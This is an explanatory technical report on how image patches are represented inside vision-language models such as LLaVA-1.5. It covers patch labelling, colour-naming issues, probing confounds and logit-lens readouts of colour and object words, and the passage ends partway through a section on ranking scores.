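# Reading Colour and Object Identity from Image Patches Inside Vision-Language Models

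## How an image patch becomes a vector in a language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Most open VLMs combine a vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of vectors, with a language model, which generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A small network called the connector maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space. The language model then processes a few hundred image vectors in the same sequence as the vectors for the text tokens. Each image vector represents one patch, which is a small square of the image, or a few neighbouring patches. Researchers extract these vectors from the language model's intermediate layers and try to determine what the patch shows, such as whether it is red or part of a dog. The results can help explain how visual information turns into language, and whether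 a model that answers wrongly lacked the right information or failed to use it.

Much of this work uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, an openly released model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its design is simple enough that one can follow a single photograph through the whole model.

### From pixels to visual tokens

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented the first version of LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant). Within months, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented version 1.5.

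The encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, so a photograph of any other shape must first be made square. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes cropping the photograph to a square and then resizing it. However, Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation says that programmers must turn on padding to match the original code's output. The choice affects which pixels each patch covers, because cropping cuts the ends off a wide photograph, while padding adds bars that contain no object.

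The encoder divides the prepared image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. Each patch starts as 588 numbers (196 pixels with three colour values each). Suppose the photograph shows a red car, and the patch in row 10, column 5 (counting from zero) falls on its door. Patches enter the sequence row by row, so this one is number 10 × 24 + 5 = 245.

The encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a network of about 0.3 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it jointly with a text encoder so that an image and its caption would receive similar vectors. Inside CLIP, information flows between all patches, so the vector that leaves the encoder for patch 245 can contain information about the wheel below it or the street behind, as well as its own 196 pixels. LLaVA takes the patch vectors from CLIP's second-to-last layer and leaves out the extra vector that CLIP uses to summarise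 the whole image.

The connector then maps each patch's 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the length of the language model's word vectors. In the first LLaVA it was a single matrix. Version 1.5 uses two layers with a nonlinear function, GELU, between them:

$$v_i = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 z_i + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $z_i$ is CLIP's vector for patch $i$ and $v_i$ is the visual token. The connector processes each patch separately. When Liu and colleagues added the second layer, the score on the question-answering test GQA rose only from 46.8 to 47.3 points, so a plain matrix works almost as well.

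In LLaVA-1.5's standard prompt, the 576 visual tokens come between the marker that opens the user's turn and the question. Another marker follows the question, and the model generates its answer after that marker.

### Hidden states and the layers that update them

LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model is Vicuna-7B, a stack of 32 layers that holds, by the count of Neo and colleagues, more than 95% of the whole system's parameters. Every position in the sequence, whether it began as a word or as a patch, has a vector of 4,096 numbers that each layer updates. The vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_i^l$, and the update is a sum:

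$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

For a patch, $h_i^0$ is the visual token $v_i$. The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and $f_i^l$ comes from a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Content from early layers can reach the last layer, although a later layer can cancel it by adding its negative. One photograph produces 576 × 32 = 18,432 hidden states at patch positions, which the rest of this report draws on.

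Attention works by matching. Each position's hidden state yields a query, a key and a value, all by multiplication with learned matrices. The product of one position's query with another's key gives a score. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the weighted sum of the values is what the position receives:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

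where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The matrix $M$ is the causal mask. Its entry $M_{ij}$ is 0 when position $j$ is at or before position $i$, and minus infinity when $j$ comes later, which forces the weight on later positions to zero. Language models need the mask because they learn to predict the next token, and the task would be trivial if the next token were already available.

After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix holds one vector of 4,096 numbers for each of roughly 32,000 vocabulary tokens, so the multiplication gives every token a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. In ordinary use, the model does not turn the states at patch positions into output words in this way, but a researcher can multiply any hidden state by $W_U$, including that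 of patch 245 after layer 15. This method is called the logit lens.

### Why the question cannot reach the patches

The causal mask lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The question comes after the image, so it cannot reach patch 245 at any layer, either directly or through the earlier positions that patch 245 attends to. The hidden states of patch 245 are therefore identical whether the user asks about the car's colour or about the weather. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Encoded but Unused* that visual tokens in such models hold only information from the image. This makes the readings much easier to interpret, because a readout of "red" at patch 245 cannot come from the word "red" in the question.

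All this depends on the order of the prompt, because text placed before the image does affect the patch vectors. When training the first LLaVA, Liu and colleagues randomly placed the image before or after the first question.

The mask also gives patches different amounts of context. Within the language model, the top-left patch can attend to no other patch, while the bottom-right patch can attend to all 575 others. CLIP's two-way attention reduces this imbalance because every patch already carries some context from other patches when it enters the language model.

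### How other open models differ

*Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) studies LLaVA and two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 3. Its token count for Qwen3-VL is an average over 740 photographs.

| Model | Layers | Length of hidden state | Visual tokens per image | Patches per visual token | Attention between visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 4,096 | 576 | 1 | earlier ones only |
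| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 265 (mean) | 4 | earlier ones only |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 2,560 | 256 | 16 | both directions |

Qwen3-VL processes images near their original size and shape, so the number of visual tokens varies. Its connector merges each block of 2 by 2 patches into one token. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes a departure from the simple residual update, called DeepStack, which takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. Anything new in a patch's state after layer 3 may therefore have come partly from the encoder, whereas in LLaVA the language model's layers compute all of it.

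Gemma 3 resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels and divides it into 4,096 patches. The network printout in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) includes a step that averages blocks of 4 by 4 patches, leaving 256 visual tokens. Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a small object may share its token with the background. Tokens of one image attend to each other in both directions, but attention is causal elsewhere, so image tokens cannot attend to a question that follows them (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*).

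Some models do let image tokens attend to the prompt. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a small Google model with unmasked attention over the image and prompt together, so that image tokens can "lookahead" at the task. A readout that finds "red" at one of PaliGemma's patches might therefore be detecting information from the prompt rather than the image.

Some vision-language models no longer have a separate vision encoder. Most sizes of Gemma 4 keep one, but the 12-billion-parameter version described in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does not. It uses a single matrix multiplication to map raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model's input space, so recognising an object such as a car must happen in the language model's own layers.

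### The puzzle

Nothing in LLaVA's training directly rewards a patch's hidden state for resembling a word. Training had two stages. In the first, the developers adjusted only the connector, on 558,000 image-text pairs in the case of version 1.5. In the second they adjusted the connector and the language model together, on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. CLIP stayed fixed throughout. In both stages the loss, the quantity that training reduces, counts only the tokens $y_t$ of the answer:

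$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{answer}} \log p(y_t \mid \text{image},\, \text{instruction},\, y_{<t})$$

One could compute a next-token prediction at position 245, but the loss does not include it. There would hardly be a correct answer to compare it with, because the next item in the sequence is another patch, and *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) notes that many multimodal models have no vocabulary tokens for their non-text input.

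Training does shape the patch vectors indirectly, because the answer tokens attend to them. This makes the vectors useful for producing the answer, but they need not resemble word vectors. Neo and colleagues treat the connector's outputs as soft prompts, vectors that steer a language model without matching any entry in its vocabulary. By their account, the patch on the car door does not enter the language model as something close to the word vector for "car". Yet they found that the hidden states at patch positions move towards meaningful words in later layers, "despite the LM not being explicitly trained to do so". Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, dispute the account of the early vectors, arguing that they look meaningless largely because researchers compared them with isolated vocabulary entries.

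The model's training and architecture may help explain the drift towards words. During the first stage the language model was frozen, so the connector could lower the loss only by producing vectors that layers trained on text could already process. Those layers also apply the same weights at every position. If they push the hidden state at a text position towards a likely next word, they may well do something similar at position 245. CLIP's training on captions might also contribute, though it matched captions with a summary of the whole image, not with single patches. These arguments are not enough to predict which words should appear, at which layer, or for what share of patches.

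### Four claims about what a patch contains

"The model represents the car's colour" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one often fails to support the next.

The weakest claim is that the information is *present*, meaning that some function, however complicated, could distinguish hidden states for red patches from the others. This is easy to satisfy, since even a scrambled image file contains the picture in this sense. It is also hard to rule out. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a probe's failure is poor evidence of absence, because another probe might succeed.

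Information is *linearly readable* if a weighted sum can recover it. For example, red is linearly readable if there are weights $w$ and a constant $b$ for which $w \cdot h + b$ is usually positive for red patches and negative for others. A linear probe is a small classifier that learns such weights from labelled examples. Linear readability matters because the model's layers also start by computing weighted sums, which produce queries, keys and values, so a later layer could in principle extract the same information as a linear probe.

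For colour to be *expressed in vocabulary*, the weights used to read it must come from the model itself. The vector for "red" in the unembedding matrix must give the patch a high score compared with the vectors for other words. Krojer and colleagues therefore describe methods of this kind as unsupervised versions of linear probing. A colour expressed in vocabulary is more or less linearly readable too, but information can be linearly readable without being expressed in vocabulary. For example, Kitano and colleagues found directions in the hidden states that track a patch's position in the image, which no single token naturally represents.

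The last claim is that the model *uses* the information, meaning that its answer would change if the information were different or missing. A readout alone cannot establish this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a hidden state can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. Veikherman and colleagues give the example of a model that calls a red traffic light green. Its hidden states may have lacked the evidence for red, or they may have held evidence that the model failed to use. The wrong answer is the same in both cases. Researchers have not always distinguished these claims. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that some took a good probe score to indicate how the original model achieves its behaviour, which is a claim about use.

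Testing any of the four requires access to the network's internals. A probe needs the hidden states, and a vocabulary readout also needs the unembedding matrix. Testing whether the model uses the information requires altering vectors or blocking attention while it runs. LLaVA's developers released their code, data and trained weights, and a single setting in Hugging Face's version returns the hidden states of every layer. Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 also have public weights. Researchers cannot run any of these tests through a commercial service that returns only text, so the published evidence comes mostly from models of a few billion parameters, and outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on the strongest closed models.

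## Choosing images and labelling each patch

Researchers can judge a readout of "red" or "car" at a patch only if they know, independently of the model, what the patch shows. Image datasets rarely label individual patches. They annotate whole images or objects, so researchers must convert those annotations into one label per visual token. The choice of images also determines which other explanations of a correct readout remain possible.

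### Pure colours, synthetic scenes and photographs

The simplest test image has a single colour. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* uses four such images, in red, green, blue and black, which give 4 × 576 = 2,304 LLaVA patches whose labels are certain. A failed readout therefore can't be due to a wrong label. But each patch has the same colour as the whole image, so a successful readout does not show that a patch's hidden state describes that patch in particular.

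Synthetic scenes add objects and keep the labels exact. CLEVR is a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple 3D shapes. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a readout of the same name, uses CLEVR for two separate tests. At the patches of a red cube, one test checks for "cube" and the other for "red". For *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) drew their own scenes from six colours and six shapes. They aligned the objects with the patch grid, which avoids ambiguous patches at the objects' edges.

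However, such images are easy. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), probes for six colours scored between 99.6% and 100% on newly generated test images in three models, using only the connector's output. Scores this high leave little room to compare methods, and we cannot tell from them whether the same probes would identify the colour of a car door in the shade.

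COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, includes outlines (segmentation masks) of the objects in each picture but no colour labels. Visual Genome has colour labels because its annotators attached attributes to individual objects in real scenes, such as "green" and "tall" for a tree (*Visual Genome*, 2016). The dataset also records relations between objects, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues could take "man holding pole" and look for "hold" at the patches covering the man and the pole.

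*Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild* (2021) says that Visual Genome's attribute labels are noisy and sparse, and that none are negative. If an annotator wrote only "tall" for a green tree, a readout of "green" would count as an error. The paper's dataset, Visual Attributes in the Wild (VAW), has 620 attributes and some explicit negative labels, which come from phrases that single out an object. If "the red car" picks out one car among several, the others get the label "not red". This step produced 220,049 positive and 21,799 negative labels.

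| Images | Location of the object | Colour label | Colour independent of object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure colour | no object | exact | no object |
| CLEVR | exact | exact | yes |
| COCO | outline | none | no |
| Visual Genome | box | annotators' words, often missing | no |
| VAW | outline or box | annotators' words, some negatives | no |

Researchers usually filter their photographs. Kitano and colleagues kept the 74 COCO categories whose names appear in at least ten captions, and sampled ten photographs for each. Veikherman and colleagues used 6,074 VAW images. They removed any object with two colours, and any image with, for example, both a red and a blue car, because "the car" would be ambiguous. This second filter makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many patterned objects and crowded scenes, which are probably the hardest for models.

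### From an outline to a patch label

The edge of an object such as a car can run through the middle of a patch, so one patch may contain both car and background. The researcher first has to crop, pad and resize the object's outline exactly as the model's software processes the photograph, or every label will be shifted. Counting the pixels of each category in patch $i$ then gives $a_{i,c}$, the share of the patch that category $c$ covers.

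*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* gives patch $i$ the label $c$ if $a_{i,c} > 0.5$. Kitano and colleagues choose the category with the largest share,

$$\text{label}(i) = \arg\max_{c} a_{i,c},$$

among their 74 categories, and use "background" only if the patch overlaps none of them.

Suppose a patch at the edge of the red car contains 78 pixels of car (40%), 30 pixels of a passer-by (15%) and 88 pixels of road (45%). Nothing covers more than half, so the majority rule gives no label and the patch drops out of the analysis. The largest-overlap rule gives "car" because road, though it covers more of the patch, is not one of the 74 categories. If the patch were 5% car and 95% road, the largest-overlap rule would still give "car", but the majority rule would give "road" because the labels used in the Semantic Hub study include surroundings as well as objects.

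The majority rule therefore gives cleaner labels but loses small objects. A distant bird that never fills half a patch has no labelled patch. The largest-overlap rule keeps the bird, but it also labels some patches that mostly show sky as "bird". A readout of "sky" at one of those patches counts as a mistake.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues are even more inclusive, counting every token that touches an object's outline. This does little harm to their main score, which requires the right word to be among the ten highest-scoring words for at least one of the object's tokens. This score favours large objects, which have more tokens and so more chances to meet this requirement. Their second score averages the word's probability over all the object's tokens, so poorly matched edge tokens can lower it.

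Gemma 3's tokens are larger than LLaVA's, so they will contain a mixture more often. A difference between the two models might then reflect token size rather than anything the models learned. Scoring interior and edge tokens separately would help show whether it does.

### Pixel colour and surface colour

The outline of a car doesn't show what colour the car is, so each patch needs a separate colour label. One option is to average the patch's pixels, as Kitano and colleagues do when they look for colour in hidden states. This works for a plain surface in even light. But if half of a patch is pure red (255, 0, 0) and half is white (255, 255, 255), the average is about (255, 128, 128), a pink that appears nowhere in the patch.

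Shadow causes a different problem. The pixels of a red door in deep shade might average (90, 25, 25), and a person who saw only that patch might call it brown. Someone who sees the whole photograph will still call the door red. Psychologists call this colour constancy. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a white wall, which takes on different shades as the light changes but still looks white. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026) notes that people judge surface colours quite stably even though they are poor at estimating the illumination.

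Annotated object colours, such as those in VAW, usually describe the colour of the object's surface. But each label applies to the whole object, and a car labelled red also has black tyres and grey windows. A readout of "black" at a tyre patch would be marked wrong even though it is correct for that patch. Veikherman and colleagues reduce this problem by combining scores over all tokens in the object's region, for example by taking the mean or median, so that no single patch has to match. For claims about individual patches, it seems safest to base the main score on patches where the pixel average and annotation agree, and to report the others separately.

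### Colour words

A blue-green patch may have no single correct label, even if its colour is measured perfectly. Human colour categories overlap and differ in size, with green covering much more of colour space than yellow, according to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026). *Semantic Context Matters* (2026) describes earlier findings that speakers agree strongly on names in some regions and much less at the boundaries between them.

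Veikherman and colleagues merged 61 colour terms in VAW into 11, using a mapping that GPT-5.6 proposed and the researchers reviewed. "Beige" and "ivory" became white, "tan" became brown and "burgundy" became red. Some choices are debatable, such as mapping "off white" to gray, which means a model that favours "white" for an off-white wall is counted as wrong.

Vision-language models name colours somewhat differently from people and from one another. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed plain colour images to models with seven to nine billion parameters. The answers matched human names for 83% to 100% of 111 typical, saturated colours, depending on the model. On a fuller set of 330 colours, agreement with two computational models of human naming was only 64% to 83%. The researchers then asked the models to name each of 957 colours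 100 times. Twenty-one terms that all the models shared made up about two thirds of the answers. GLM-4.1V called a wide range of shades simply "blue", while Qwen2.5 often distinguished "light blue" from "dark blue".

CLIP-style models also depart from human usage. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 of them on 100 words and found that many of their colour choices were further from the human consensus than disagreement among people would explain. These experiments test the models' outputs, not their patch states, but they suggest starting with typical colours, which people and models mostly call by the same word.

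Vocabulary readouts are also limited because they score one token at a time. A word like "turquoise" may consist of several tokens, and "light blue" is at least two. The same word can also have several vocabulary entries, such as one with a capital letter and one with a space in front. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* uses whichever form has the higher probability. Veikherman and colleagues take the best rank among four forms. Banayeeanzade and colleagues try six and keep only those that the model's tokenizer stores as a single token. They reject using only a word's first token, because a token such as "Re" begins many unrelated words.

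Because tokenizers differ, this filter may leave two models with different lists of testable colours, and rare colour names are the most likely to be removed. A linear probe avoids this problem because its labels don't have to be words in the vocabulary. With either approach, "orange" is still ambiguous at a patch showing an orange, because the colour and the object have the same name.

### Objects with typical colours

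Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a probe that predicts "yellow" at a banana patch may be detecting the banana rather than its colour. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) measured how well probes can predict an object's typical colour when the image has no colour. They collected about five images for each of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, turned them grey and evened out the brightness. Then they trained linear probes to predict one of ten typical colours from the average of an image's patch vectors.

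In five vision encoders, the best layer reached 40% to 44%, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. Visual tokens inside the language models of three VLMs gave similar results, with peaks of 41% to 43%. In the encoders, scores were 33 to 40 percentage points higher on colour images than on grey ones, so visible colour also matters. Subtracting one score from the other does not isolate the contribution of the pixels, because a probe tested on a yellow banana can use both the visible colour and the object's identity.

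To check whether the grey images kept some trace of the original colour, Chen and colleagues used pairs of photographs in which one copy had been altered to give the object an unusual colour, such as blue for a strawberry. Once the altered copies were converted to grey, probes could not recover the unusual colour from them but could still recover the typical one. The information about typical colour must have come from the object's shape, texture or other features associated with that kind of object.

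Splitting the data by kind of object does not remove this confound. All images of bananas were on the same side of the train-test split, so the probe could not memorise that bananas are yellow. It still scored well above chance, presumably because grey bananas share something with grey lemons or daffodils. A convincing test of visible colour therefore needs recoloured photographs, or synthetic scenes where any object can have any colour. The confound may also affect the models' answers. When Chen and colleagues asked three VLMs for the colour of the object in grey images, the models gave the expected answer, "gray", only 15% to 23% of the time.

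### Position and shared photographs

Sky is usually at the top of a photograph and road at the bottom. Since hidden states contain information about position, a probe could predict "blue" or "car" fairly well by learning where such patches tend to be. One way to handle this is to train a separate probe for every position and layer, as *Seeing Beyond Redundancy* (2026) does, though it predicts properties of the whole image, such as its largest object. In LLaVA this would mean 18,432 probes. Each could still learn that its own position usually shows sky, so its score needs to be compared with the score from always guessing the most common label there. A control that needs less compute is a single classifier that receives only the row and column of the patch, which a probe on the hidden state has to outperform.

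Splitting patches randomly between the training and test sets can inflate scores even more. Patches 245 and 246 may show the same door in the same light, and CLIP mixes information from the rest of the photograph into both vectors. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the probe can succeed by recognising the door. All patches from one photograph must therefore go in the same set.

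Counting patches therefore overstates the amount of evidence. The 740 photographs used by Kitano and colleagues yield 426,240 LLaVA patches but only 740 separate scenes, and error bars should reflect the smaller number. Colour probes can also be tested more strictly, by holding out whole kinds of object from training. This does not work for object names, because a probe trained without bananas cannot output the label "banana". Chen and colleagues therefore held out whole kinds of object for their colour probes and single images for their object probes.

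### Text before the image

With causal attention, a question can influence the patches only if it comes before them. The colour test in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* put the question "What is the color in the image?" before the image, so every patch could attend to the word "color".

Song and colleagues found such influence in two other models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Using runs with no text before the image, they defined a direction for each colour as the average hidden state of objects of that colour minus the average for all objects. Putting "Focus on the color of each object in the image" before the image moved the objects' states further along their own colour directions than a prompt that merely described the objects. An instruction to focus on shape had the same effect for shape. In another test, a probe could identify which object a preceding question was about, but its accuracy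 was at chance when they replaced the question with an empty prompt or a plain description.

The question in the Semantic Hub study named no particular colour and was the same for all four images, so it cannot explain why red patches gave "red" and blue patches "blue". However, it could have made colour words in general more likely. This could have raised the study's results, which counted how often the right colour word ranked above every other word in the vocabulary. Repeating the test with the image before the question would show whether this happened.

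The same concern applies to the CLEVR tests of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, where an instruction to describe the objects' shape and colour comes before the image. Their comparison between readouts is still fair, because all the readouts start from the same hidden states, but the scores might be lower without the instruction.

Kitano and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the model no text at all. Veikherman and colleagues put the image before the question, which is essential because the question lists all eleven possible colours. One can check such a design by running the same photograph with two different questions and comparing the hidden states at the patch positions, which should be identical up to rounding error.

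## Reading patches with the model's own vocabulary

Once each patch has a label, researchers need a readout to compare with that label. The simplest is the logit lens, which requires no training. It applies the language model's final word-scoring step to the patch's representation partway through the network.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, using it on GPT-2, a text-only language model. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues applied it to image patches in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024). Neo and colleagues independently reported similar findings, and *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* followed within weeks.

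### How the logit lens works

The lens takes the hidden state $h_i^l$ of patch $i$ after layer $l$, normalises it, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and ranks the resulting word scores. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i^l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^l)\big)$$

In LLaVA, the normalisation divides the state by its root mean square, so the state's length no longer matters. It then multiplies each of the state's 4,096 numbers by a factor learned in training.

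Suppose the hidden state of the patch on the car door had only two numbers, (1, 7), and the vocabulary only four words. The mean of the squares is (1 + 49) / 2 = 25, and its square root is 5. If the learned factors are all 1, dividing the hidden state by 5 gives the normalised state, (0.2, 1.4). The score for "red", whose vector is (1, 2), is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.4 = 3.

| Word | Vector in $W_U$ | Score | Probability |
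|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 2) | 3 | 66% |
| car | (3, 1) | 2 | 24% |
| the | (−2, 1) | 1 | 9% |
| blue | (2, −1) | −1 | 1% |

The top word is "red" and the second is "car", so this patch would count as a success in a colour test but as a failure in an object test that considers only the top word.

Published formulas, including the one from Neo and colleagues, often leave out the normalisation. Without it, every score in the example would be five times larger. The order of the words would stay the same, but the probability of "red" would rise from 66% to 99%. In a real model the learned factors are not all equal, so skipping the normalisation can also change the order.

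The lens can work before the last layer because anything an early layer adds in the direction of "red" can stay in the residual stream until the end. At a text position, the readings from successive layers tend to approach the model's final prediction. A patch has no next word to predict, so its top word is better understood as the vocabulary entry that best matches the hidden state.

### Colour words on plain images

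The simplest colour test is in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, which used pure red, green, blue and black images with 2,304 patches in total. At each layer of LLaVA-7B, the researchers counted how often the top word, out of the entire vocabulary, was the name of the image's colour. In the best intermediate layers, this happened at just over 20% of patches. As a baseline, they counted how often the top word was "white", which none of the images showed.

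The result is far above chance, since a word picked at random would be right about once in 32,000 tries. But the score is low for images that contain only one colour. Even at the best layer, nearly four patches in five had some other word at the top.

The 20% average over four images could also hide large differences between them, with most patches in one image decoding to the colour word and hardly any in the others. Patches of the same image have identical pixels, so if only some decode to the colour word, the difference must come from their positions and what the network computes from them. The prompt may also have made the colour word more likely, since it mentioned "color" before the image.

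### Caption nouns and segmentation labels

The same researchers tested photographs with a more lenient measure, which uses a word's probability and does not require the word to rank first. For each of 1,000 captioned COCO images, they added up the lens probabilities of all the caption's nouns at each patch and averaged the totals over patches. The baseline used nouns from an unrelated caption, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the correct one and adjusted for the number of nouns. The correct nouns received more probability than the mismatched ones in both LLaVA and Chameleon, a vision-language model from Meta.

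However, caption nouns describe the whole photograph, so a patch of sky above a dog would raise the score if it decoded to "dog". The researchers therefore repeated the test with COCO's segmentation labels, measuring the probability of the label that covers more than half of each patch. The baseline was a different category chosen at random. In LLaVA, the correct labels received much more probability than the random ones, which stayed near zero.

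This baseline is easy to beat. In a photograph of a kitchen, the random category might be "zebra". A patch on the sink could give "sink" a higher probability than "zebra" just because CLIP has mixed information about the whole kitchen into that patch. A harder test would compare "sink" with "refrigerator" in a kitchen that has both.

Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. For each of COCO's 80 object categories $o$, they took the highest probability that the lens gives the word at any patch and any layer:

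$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i}\; p_i^l(o)$$

When an object's name had several tokens, they used the token with the highest probability. In 5,000 COCO images, $c_o$ was generally higher for objects that were present than for absent ones, both in LLaVA-1.5 and in another model, InstructBLIP. They then took the maximum separately for each LLaVA patch to map where in the photograph a word scores highly. The high values fell mainly on the patches that showed the object, and the maps outlined objects about as well as leading methods that also had no training for that task. These results are hard to explain if every patch reflects only the whole scene.

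For Chameleon, the correct labels in the Semantic Hub study's segmentation test scored above the random ones at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. This may be because Meta trained Chameleon to predict pieces of images as well as words, so a patch's hidden state may be closer to the next piece of the image than to an English noun. The patches still have some relation to words, since the same researchers could change Chameleon's answers by replacing the patches with word vectors.

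### Object names in photographs

Neo and colleagues used a stricter criterion for objects, counting a patch as correct only if its top word was the object's name. They chose 170 COCO photographs with large objects, typically about half the image's width and a third of its height. For each photograph, they found the layer of LLaVA-1.5 with the most correct patches. At that layer, on average, 23.7% of the object's patches were correct. The best layer was on average 25.7 out of 33, a count that apparently includes the input to the first layer.

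They repeated the test on 253 photographs with Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from Alibaba, and the figure fell to 6.5%, at layer 25.1 out of 29 on average. Unlike LLaVA, this model had some correct patches even in early layers. The two models differ in size, vocabulary, training and the number of patches per visual token, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph raises these figures. Suppose one photograph has 30% correct patches at layer 24 and 10% at layer 27, while another has 10% at layer 24 and 30% at layer 27. Picking the best layer for each gives an average of 30%, but either layer used for both photographs gives only 20%. In general, if $s_{n,l}$ is the share of correct patches for photograph $n$ at layer $l$,

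$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \max_l s_{n,l} \;\ge\; \max_l \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} s_{n,l}.$$

The choice also requires knowing the right answer, so nobody could make it for an unlabelled photograph. It would be fairer to choose one layer using some photographs and report its score on others.

Still, the best layer may really differ between objects, and between properties of the same object. In examples that Veikherman and colleagues show from LLaVA-1.6-7B, patches on a plate decoded to nothing meaningful in the early layers, and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards. For a hat and a bowl, "hat" and "bowl" were already at the top in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appeared later.

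Requiring an exact match, by contrast, lowers the figures. In one of Neo and colleagues' examples, patches on a patterned sweater decoded to "swe", "diam" and "cross". The first two look like the beginnings of "sweater" and "diamond", and "diamond" and "cross" describe the pattern. COCO has no category for sweaters and would label these patches "person", so all three readings would count as errors even though they are more specific than the label. In a photograph of a child in a go-kart, the lens gave "look" and "gaz", presumably the start of "gaze", where one might expect "face".

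The lens can also return words in other languages. For a photograph of a switch, it returned the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean characters. Such words don't match an English list of object names, even when they fit the image.

A sensible word at a patch is not always evidence of what that patch contains. In a photograph of apples, number words appeared at patches in the background, perhaps as a count of the apples. When Neo and colleagues removed the information in those visual tokens, the numbers still appeared, so they must have come from other patches or from the language model's own processing.

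Krojer and colleagues judged the words by meaning instead of requiring an exact match. They gave GPT-5 the lens's top five words and the image, with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours. A reading counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the image. On 1,020 cases, GPT-5's verdicts agreed fairly well with the researchers' (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

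By this standard, the logit lens gave interpretable words for fewer than 25% of patches in the early layers of all nine models that Krojer and colleagues built. In most models the share rose steeply in later layers, reaching 60% to 80% at layers 24 and 30 in those that use OLMo, an open language model. These figures are not comparable with the 23.7% above, because here a patch counts as a success if any one of five words fits, even if that word names something elsewhere in the image.

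In these nine models, the researchers trained only the connector and left the language model as it was after training on text, so the layers that bring patches closer to words had never adjusted to images. The rise therefore supports the idea that text-trained layers also push the states at patch positions towards words.

### Weaker readings in newer models

The logit lens may work unusually well on LLaVA. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, report that logit lens maps often work poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. They attribute this to information spreading from the visual tokens to the text tokens. That spread does not by itself explain a poor reading, because copying information to a text position does not remove it from the patch, and when the image comes before the question, the causal mask stops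 the question from mixing into the patches.

Their remedy was to train the model so that patches decode to the right words. For a word $v$, such as "cat", they added this term to the usual loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{i\in P'}\log p_i(v)\;-\;\frac{1}{|P\setminus P'|}\sum_{i\in P\setminus P'}\log\big(1-p_i(v)\big)$$

$P$ is the set of all patches, $P'$ is the set of patches that overlap a box around the cat, and $p_i(v)$ is the lens probability of "cat" at patch $i$ after the last layer. The first part of the loss rewards a high probability on the cat, and the second a low probability elsewhere. After this fine-tuning, the maps for Qwen2.5-VL followed the objects much more closely.

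The improvement shows that the architecture allows patches to decode clearly to words. It does not prove that the original hidden states held the same information, because the fine-tuning changed them.

### Comparing a word with its competitors

A colour word can rank far from the top and still be informative. Veikherman and colleagues therefore compare it only with other colours. Their score for a patch is the share of competing tokens that rank below the correct word:

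$$s_i^l = \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u\in T^-}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{rank}_i^l(u) > r_i^l\big]$$

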